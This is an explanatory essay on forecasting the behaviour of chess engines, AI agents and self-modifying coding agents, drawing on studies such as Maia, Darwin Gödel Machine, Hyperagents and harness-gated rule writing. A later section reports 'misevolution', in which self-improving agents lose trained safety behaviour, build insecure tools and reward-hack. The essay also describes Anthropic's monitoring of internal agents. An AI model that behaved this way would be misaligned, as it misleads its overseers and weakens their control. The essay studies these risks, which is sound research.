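Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, found that people don't choose at random between equally good chess moves. If they did, such moves would limit how well even a perfect judge of chess could predict their choices. Regan examined positions in which the program Stockfish 7 gave its top two moves the same value and the player chose one of them. Players rated 2000 chose the move that Stockfish listed first 58.7% of the time, and players rated 2600 did so 60.2% of the time.

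Stockfish would have played no worse with the two moves listed in the opposite order, and some of the games dated from 1971, long before the program existed. Players chose the first move less often when it was better by a hundredth of a pawn (52.9% and 54.8% for the two groups) than when the moves were tied. Regan and Haworth had earlier suggested that in ties, the move listed first may have looked better in the engine's first, shallow searches. A person looking only a few moves ahead might favour it for the same reason. Knowing how moves look at first glance may therefore help predict choices that their true values don't settle.

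### Models that learn to predict people

Finding the best chess move is a different task from predicting the move a person will play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) separated the two tasks by training a family of networks called Maia on human games. They tested Maia and two chess engines on games from the website Lichess, using about 500,000 positions from each of nine groups of players rated from 1100 to 1900. They discarded the first five moves by each side and any move made with less than 30 seconds left.

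The engines were Stockfish, limited to various search depths, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The table shows which group each program predicted best.

| Program | Players it predicted best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
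| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level of those it had learned from. The network trained on players rated 1900 was only 46% accurate for those rated 1100. When each level had its own network, accuracy rose by only about two percentage points from the weakest players to the strongest. Much of the trend in Regan and Haworth's table may therefore come from using a single strong engine to predict everybody.

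Playing strength and forecasting skill also did not rise together in Maia. AlphaZero owes much of its strength to searching ahead, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search before answering, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. Giving it the previous six moves by each player raised accuracy by about 3 points. Stockfish predicted people's moves about equally well at search depths of 11, 13 and 15, although its playing strength differs a good deal between those depths.

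All the models predicted a person's move more accurately when the move was good, and when one move was clearly better than the rest. Maia was also nearly always better than Leela at predicting large mistakes. Human errors are hard to predict, but they are regular enough for a network to learn some of them.

Later models have improved by using more information about the player and the game. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one model for all skill levels. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that the model receives the position and both players' rating bands, with 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Otter* (2026) cites an average accuracy for Maia-2 of 53.25% across groups of players, and 51.72% for players rated up to 1600. If the average covers the three groups in the Maia-2 tests, the two stronger groups must average about 54%.

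Otter reached 55.23%, though the comparison used Maia-2's published figures. A version given only the position scored 47.61%. The full version also used the clock and the earlier moves of the game, which probably account for most of the difference of nearly eight points.

*Chessformer* (2026) introduced a more recent network, Maia-3, trained on fast Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025 and resampled so that every skill level had equal weight. A model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) that takes account of the players' clocks beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points on 1.49 million positions. The lead grew to 4.92 points when players were nearly out of time, and scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those points. Maia-3's training data included no positions where players were that short of time, which put it at a disadvantage there.

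These gains came from the predictor learning something about the players' situation, not from any difference in the players' skill. The courier company's dispatcher might improve in a similar way with access to the traffic reports that the planner uses. But even when trained on huge numbers of past games, a model such as Otter still mispredicts nearly half of people's moves.

### When the predictor is weaker

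None of these experiments tested how well weak players can forecast the moves of progressively stronger engines. That would be the most direct test of Vinge's principle, but it seems to be missing from the chess literature.

The nearest substitute comes from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who counted how often pairs of programs chose the same move in the same position. We can treat a weak program's choice as a prediction of a stronger program's choice. The numbers after Leela's name are its internal strength ratings, which can't be compared with human ratings.

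| Program used as the predictor | Leela 1600 | Leela 2200 | Leela 2700 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 44% | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 39% | 48% | 54% | 57% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 29% | 37% | 43% | 47% |

When Leela 1000 makes the predictions, Leela becomes harder to predict with each step up in strength, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. When either of the other two programs makes them, Leela becomes easier to predict. The two versions of the three-move game differed in the same way. Early versions of Leela come from the same training process and probably favor many of the same moves, so Leela 1000 starts with an advantage that fades as Leela's play changes. Maia was trained on human games, so its choices were a poor guide to an engine that was still moving almost at random. But many of Maia's choices were sensible moves, and Leela chose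 more of those as it improved.

In these results, the first row is also the closest case to a system predicting its own successor. If a self-improving system assumed that its later versions would make the same choices it does, it would be wrong more and more often.

Still, this was not a real forecasting test, because Leela 1000 was choosing its own move and made no allowance for its opponent's greater strength. Agreement is also the same in both directions, so the 28% figure equally measures how well Leela 3200 would predict Leela 1000, and it cannot show whether being weaker makes prediction hard. Finally, all the positions came from human games and may not resemble those that two strong engines would reach.

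A weaker predictor can still fail by stopping its search too early and giving the best move a low probability. *depth of satisficing* (2015), a blog post on modelling chess players, describes sacrifices that look poor until quite far into the search and then turn out to be the best move. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study missed most of AlphaZero's moves before their lesson, but this does not show how often a grandmaster could predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game, because they were looking for the best move rather than predicting AlphaZero's, and the researchers had chosen positions that contained unfamiliar ideas.

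A better experiment would run engines of increasing strength on the same set of positions. Players of different ratings, told which engine they were forecasting, would give probabilities for its moves. If Vinge's principle holds in its stronger form, a weak player's forecasts should get steadily worse as the engine improves, but the forecasts of a player who improved at the same rate should not.

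### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, the program's network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

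This number was an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, made by a network trained on human games. People often mistakenly cite it as a measure of how unpredictable AlphaGo was. AlphaGo used the network's suggestions as a starting point, then searched ahead and chose the move despite the very low estimate. A predictor with a copy of the whole program would have had a much better chance of foreseeing it.

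A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also less extraordinary than it sounds. A Go player on move 37 has more than 300 empty points available. If 200 of them each had that probability, a person would play one of those 200 in 2% of such positions. The move was remarkable because it was both unlikely for a human and strong, the same combination that distinguished Deep Blue from RandomBlue. It is an example of a capable system making a good decision that experts did not expect, but a single move that became famous for being surprising can't show whether surprises become more common as programs improve.

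### Forecasting whether a system will succeed

A forecaster can also predict how good a move will be without predicting the move itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a second network to predict only whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network clearly beat the methods they compared it with.

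*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies this approach to AI systems in general. It distinguishes a base system, which does the task, from a second system, which forecasts whether the result will be correct or safe.

In one of its examples, a data science team uses language models to tidy up text and spreadsheets. A predictor forecasts from the input and some technical information about each model whether that model will answer correctly, and the team uses a model only when the forecast is favorable. A company could similarly screen requests to a chatbot and reject those likely to lead to unsafe answers. Because the predictor is separate from the model, it can make its forecast before the model runs, and the same method can work for models from different developers.

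Suppose that a model would get 70 of 100 spreadsheets right, and that the predictor rejects 35 of the 100 without anyone needing to know what the model will write. If the model would have got 25 of the rejected ones wrong, the team ends up with 60 correct results out of 65, or 92%. People have to do the other 35 by hand, including ten that the model would have got right.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to forecast whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar tasks. They rated each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A predictor that used these ratings forecast individual successes and failures better than predictors that used the text of the question, especially on new kinds of task. This supports the claim that people can forecast whether a model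 will answer correctly without forecasting what it will answer. It doesn't show that stronger models are easier to forecast in this way, because a simple guess based on a model's average score also becomes more accurate as that score approaches 100%. The forecasts would have to beat that guess to show this.

### Agents that forecast their own success

Developers could ask the agent itself how likely it is to succeed, instead of using a separate predictor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents for this estimate before, during and after each task. Agents were overconfident in every version of the experiment, and some predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

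Suppose such an agent gave 77% for every task. Its expected Brier score would be 0.47, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always said 50% and 0.17 for one that always said 22%. A developer would predict much better by ignoring the agent's forecasts and using its past record.

Forecasts that are too high can still be useful if they are higher for the tasks the agent goes on to complete. An agent that said 80% before its successes and 70% before its failures would be badly calibrated, but a developer could use its forecasts to separate the two perfectly. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were better at telling successes from failures before starting a task than in a standard review afterwards, even though they had more information by then, possibly because an agent that has just produced a solution tends to find its own reasoning convincing. Telling the agents to look for bugs gave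 the best calibration.

In these experiments each system predicts its own behavior, so the predictor is as capable as the system it predicts. Vinge's principle therefore doesn't explain why the predictions are unreliable. If a self-modifying AI is as overconfident as these agents when it judges whether its own rewrite has worked, it will approve many rewrites that fail.

### Forecasting the answer itself

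In other experiments, models predict what they would do rather than how well they would do it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models hypothetical questions about their own behaviour, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained each model to make these predictions using examples of its own behaviour and, for comparison, trained a different model on examples of the first one's behaviour.

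The models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o's greater ability did not make up for its lack of access to whatever Llama used to predict itself.

Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions about itself tended to follow the new behaviour. If this holds more widely, a system that modifies itself might keep some ability to forecast its decisions, while an outside predictor would have to collect new examples. But the method worked only for simple questions. The models did no better at predicting themselves on tasks that were more complex or unlike those in their training. The most important decisions a self-modifying agent makes, such as how to rewrite a large program,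 are closer to these harder tasks.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage even on short tasks. They tested 21 open models on grammar and next-word prediction, comparing what each model reported when asked about a sentence with the probabilities it gave to words. A model's reports predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's reports did. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves, so both results may be right. A model may have to learn to use information about itself before it can report that information.

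A model's explanation of one decision might also help someone predict the next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) called this counterfactual simulatability. For example, a model might answer that eagles can fly and explain that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is correct, but its explanation misled the reader about how it would answer.

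Chen and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on factual questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on judgments about which of two responses people would prefer. For each explanation a model gave, they generated related questions and checked whether the model's answers matched what a reader would infer from the explanation. The explanations were often a poor guide to those answers, and the ones people found more plausible were no more reliable. Training a model to give explanations that people like therefore might not make its decisions easier to predict.

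The models tested were from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the problem may have changed. The same test would work well on a self-modifying system. After each rewrite, an engineer at the courier company could read the planner's explanation of one turn, forecast its next ten turns in similar traffic, and count how many she got right. She could then compare her score with a colleague's, who had seen the same turn without the explanation. This would show whether the explanations had stopped helping after a rewrite, even if the vans were still arriving on time.

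## What has been observed in systems that modify themselves

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that rewrite themselves and keep their old versions, so each system can be compared before and after a rewrite. Most are coding agents, which can edit their own software with the same tools they use on other software. The results show a good deal about how test scores change over the generations, but almost nothing about whether individual decisions become harder to predict.

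### An archive, a change and a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. An archive stores the agent and its descendants. Each round has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
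2. A fixed procedure goes through the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark problems, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues' system uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, because even a sensible addition, such as a tool for running tests, may help one model and confuse another. A new agent can join the archive without outscoring its parent. Its score mainly affects how often it becomes a parent, and a weak agent may be a useful starting point many rounds later.

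After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems from SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The system did worse without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes.

These gains didn't necessarily make results easier to forecast. A forecaster who knows only the agent's overall success rate on SWE-bench would have an expected Brier score of 0.16 on a single problem when that rate is 20%, and a worse score of 0.25 when it is 50%. The score would improve again only as the success rate rose above 50%. A forecaster who also knew which problems were hard could do better at both rates.

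The Darwin Gödel Machine improves at changing itself only if its tests measure the skills it needs for making changes. This is plausible for coding, but learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. Their system matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains in coding and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. When they moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the agents were still good at producing improved versions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes, not the part that solves tasks. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that improvement sped up over time or could continue without limit.

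The rule for choosing parents adds uncertainty of its own. *Predict Before You Modify* gives the version that Hyperagents uses, in which an agent's chance of selection is proportional to:

w = exp[−(n/8)³] / (1 + exp[−10(y − ȳ)])

Here n is the number of children the agent already has, y is its score, and ȳ is the average of the three best scores. If ȳ is 0.5, a childless agent that scores 0.3 is about a quarter as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.5. Even a developer who understood every agent in the archive perfectly would need to know the random numbers to predict which one would produce the next generation.

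Both systems change only their scaffolds. Ren and colleagues note in their survey that this is usually faster and easier to reverse than changing a model's weights. We may therefore learn little from these agents about a system that retrains itself.

### How far a test score reaches

When a self-modifying system improves on the problems that guide its changes, the gains do not always carry over to other problems. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate from 60.0% to 86.7% on the 60 problems that guided its changes. On two other sets of problems, its success rate fell from 64.0% to 63.3% and 62.7%. With a second model, it gained 6 points on one of these sets and none on the other. The original Darwin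 Gödel Machine paper had reported that improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models, so whether they do may depend on the model and the tasks.

The new method, ELITE, doesn't test an agent on tasks while improving it. In each generation, it makes seven separate changes to the same parent, inspects the resulting code, and combines the parts that seem compatible. The combined agent replaces the parent if it passes basic checks, such as whether the program starts and can call its tools. Over three runs, ELITE averaged 85.6% on the 60 problems, and it did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine on the other two sets.

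After one run ended, Ren and colleagues tested its intermediate agents. Of the first seven changes, six produced agents that solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the problems, and the seventh produced one that solved 3.3%. In the whole run, the share of problems solved rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, although two of them made the agent worse. Predicting improvement would therefore have been right for the run as a whole but wrong for two of the five updates.

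### Forecasting the effect of a change

*Predict Before You Modify* extends Hyperagents by making a forecast before each test. The forecaster is an editable program that gives a language model the parent agent's code and results, the proposed change, and records of earlier changes. For each coding problem, it returns the probability of each of four outcomes: the new agent solves the problem, submits a patch that fails, doesn't finish, or finishes without a patch. It does not predict the agent's specific decisions, such as what the patch will contain.

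If the new agent's predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's average past error, is lower than its parent's score, the agent that proposed the change sees the forecast and may revise its work once. In one case, an edit broke the program by leaving some instructions outside their quotation marks. The forecaster gave the new agent an 88% chance of failing to finish each task. The agent that made the edit repaired it, and the new agent then solved 11 problems.

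A useful warning can therefore prevent the outcome it predicts, and scoring it against the repaired agent would make it look like a bad forecast. To avoid this, the system forecasts again after the revision and scores only the second forecast. Every new agent then takes the test, even if it is expected to do badly.

Every five generations, the agent also rewrites the forecaster, using a record of its past errors. The new version replaces the current one only if it predicts the next five changes better. For coding, the paper scores forecasts with a Brier loss, the sum of the squared errors over all four outcomes, which ranges from 0 to 2. Giving each outcome a 25% chance always scores 0.75.

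The researchers ran the experiment five times in each setting, for 40 generations a run. In the coding runs, the rewritten forecaster had a lower loss than the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and rewriting were as likely to harm a forecaster as to help it, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. Some comparisons came from the same run, so the evidence is a little weaker than this. The improvement could also be small, as when one update reduced the loss from 0.617 to 0.595.

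That update shows how a forecaster can improve by learning which problems are hard, without understanding agents any better. The new version looked up how often past agents had solved each problem and used those rates as its starting point. For an exercise about the song "99 Bottles of Beer", it lowered its estimate of the agent's chance of success from 57% to 32%, and the agent's patch failed.

The benefit to the agents themselves is less certain. On 166 coding problems not used in their development, agents from runs with forecasts improved by a median of 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary Hyperagents. But forecasts also gave agents a chance to check their work. Agents that reconsidered every draft without seeing a forecast did somewhat worse over the 40 generations than agents with forecasts, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero with five runs.

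### Whether later agents became harder to predict

Loss can fall over time because self-modifying agents become more predictable or because the forecasters improve. To check that the forecasters had improved, *Predict Before You Modify* tested successive versions on the same set of changes, all from the first five generations of selected runs. The final forecasters had between 8.7% and 24.4% lower loss than the first ones, depending on the domain.

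Using the same changes each time isolates the forecaster's improvement, but for that reason it can't reveal anything about later agents. The following invented figures show how those agents could become harder to predict while the forecasts improved:

| Forecaster | Loss on changes to early agents | Loss on changes to late agents |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Final version | 0.50 | 0.58 |

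On early changes, the first version of the forecaster has a loss of 0.60 and the final version has a loss of 0.50, so the forecaster has improved. During an actual run, the first version forecasts early changes and the final version forecasts late ones, so the recorded loss falls from 0.60 to 0.58. Yet both versions do worse on late changes than on early ones, which can only be detected by testing the same version on different generations.

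The paper's appendices don't contain that comparison. One tests the forecaster with and without the proposed code on 15 changes from generations 10, 20 and 30. Seeing the code reduced the forecaster's loss by about 16% for paper review and 20% for robotics, which is good evidence that reading a change helps in predicting its effects. But the paper averages the three generations, so the results don't show whether there was a trend across them. Another appendix follows a single coding run in which the loss fell with each new forecaster. The agents were changing at the same time, so the fall could come from better forecasters, more predictable agents or both.

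Changing success rates would complicate even the right comparison. In the median coding run without forecasts or revisions, only 2 of 40 new agents solved at least four of their first ten problems. A forecaster can do well in such a run by predicting failure nearly every time. As agents begin to solve about half their problems, the same forecaster's loss may rise simply because failure is no longer so likely.

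### Repairs that break something else

An agent can get worse at things it used to do well even as its overall score improves. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that respond to failures by writing new rules for their own behaviour. A program the agents can't edit selects which rules to keep.

Where possible, this gate replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two that contain behaviour worth protecting. Scores range from 0 to 1. To pass, a rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, without lowering any measured score by 0.05 or more in any session.

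In 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 803 proposals settled by replays, the gate rejected 383. Of those 383, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that previously worked, so an agent that kept every successful repair would have adopted them.

The true number of harmful repairs could be higher, because the gate had at most two protected sessions to check and could easily miss damage elsewhere. It could also be lower. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would produce the same result, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless.

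Rules that pass the gate one at a time may still reduce performance when combined. In a set of tasks that involved operating apps, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna was compared with an otherwise identical agent that had no gate and wrote no rules. The agent with the gate led by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but trailed by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, which increased the number of pairs that might interact from 78 to 2,415. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well.

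The decline with GPT-5.6 Luna is weak evidence of a general tendency. Only five of the runs had data detailed enough to follow performance over time, and three of those showed the agent's advantage growing. The decline had a p-value of 0.022, but if rules had no effect over time in any of the five runs, there would be roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one result that strong.

The gate also retests all the active rules together, but this check looks for drops of at least 0.05 in stored sessions. It would miss a small decline spread across many new tasks. The courier company could have the same problem if each of the planner's rewrites made a few deliveries slightly later without making any test route late enough to raise an alarm.

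### Restoring an earlier version

Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that an engineer who tries to undo a bad rewrite may fail if the change has already affected other parts of the system. Tallam tested this in a small experiment on an agent that had a memory and a written description of itself.

The original description told the agent to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new description, and then restored the original. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained:

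(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Anyone who predicted the agent's behaviour from its restored description would have been wrong. But the memories came from conversations in which users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and an agent that remembers such users may have a good reason to keep answering them quickly. An engineer who wanted the old behaviour back could also have cleared the memory.

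Tallam's second experiment used two other models, ten tasks, and a memory of 50 neutral technical questions and answers. It measured how much the agent's answers differed from its original ones, without using a model as judge. After the original description was restored, the answers were still about 80% as far from the originals as they had been with the new description and the memory. The memory might have preserved the changed behaviour, but adding 50 short answers to any prompt could also alter an agent's style. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition that added the memory without ever changing the description.

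### Misevolution

The harness study measured how well agents did their tasks, but not whether they also became less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls it "misevolution" when an agent's efforts to improve itself have harmful results. It examined changes to models, memories, tools and workflows, and found problems even in agents built on leading language models.

Some agents lost part of the safety behaviour their developers had trained into them. Others created or reused insecure tools. The paper also reports reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, a route planner that learned from customer ratings might start promising early deliveries it can't make, because customers give good ratings for the promise before the van arrives.

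Prompts that warned agents about these risks helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Agents could fail without adopting a different goal, because an agent that keeps using the same test of success can still drift if that test leaves out something its developers care about.

The 211 harmful repairs in the harness study fit this pattern but are not a replication, because Tayebati and colleagues measured task performance, not safety. Ren and colleagues cite Seabench, a 2026 benchmark for misalignment that arises within self-evolving agents. Rerunning the original experiments with newer models would show whether the problem has grown or shrunk as models have improved.

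### AI systems that help to build their successors

The agents in these experiments modify themselves on small sets of tasks. AI companies also use their models in the much larger job of developing new models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

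The index uses a scale from AL0, for work with no AI involvement, to AL5, for work AI does entirely by itself. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads", or AL4, means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude reaches at least AL3, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

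The 26% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of important decisions, because people could lightly supervise thousands of routine experiments and still choose what the next model learns from. A modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once, so the sharp rise since February does not measure how much more capable Claude became.

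Anthropic checks what its agents do rather than trying to foresee all of it. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its main internal platform, and a monitor examined each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system reviews records of completed work and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. People see around 50 of those records.

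The monitor has to detect harmful actions, but it doesn't have to predict them. It might approve a change to a training program that looks harmless and affects the successor's behaviour only months later.

### Following a system over generations

None of these studies tracked a system's specific decisions, mechanism and high-level behaviour together as it modified itself. The archives make such a study possible, because researchers can run an agent from generation 5 alongside its descendant from generation 40.

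Engineers could put both agents in the same situation, halfway through repairing a program, and have one fixed forecaster predict which file each will edit next and whether it will eventually solve the problem. Running each agent 30 times from that point would show how much of the forecaster's error comes from random variation. To measure how well they understand the mechanism, engineers could try to predict the effect of removing one component of the agent's code.

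If the later agent proved harder to predict, the cause might be its greater ability or the way it was produced. The researchers could distinguish between these by including a third agent, designed by people, that solved about as many problems as the agent from generation 40.
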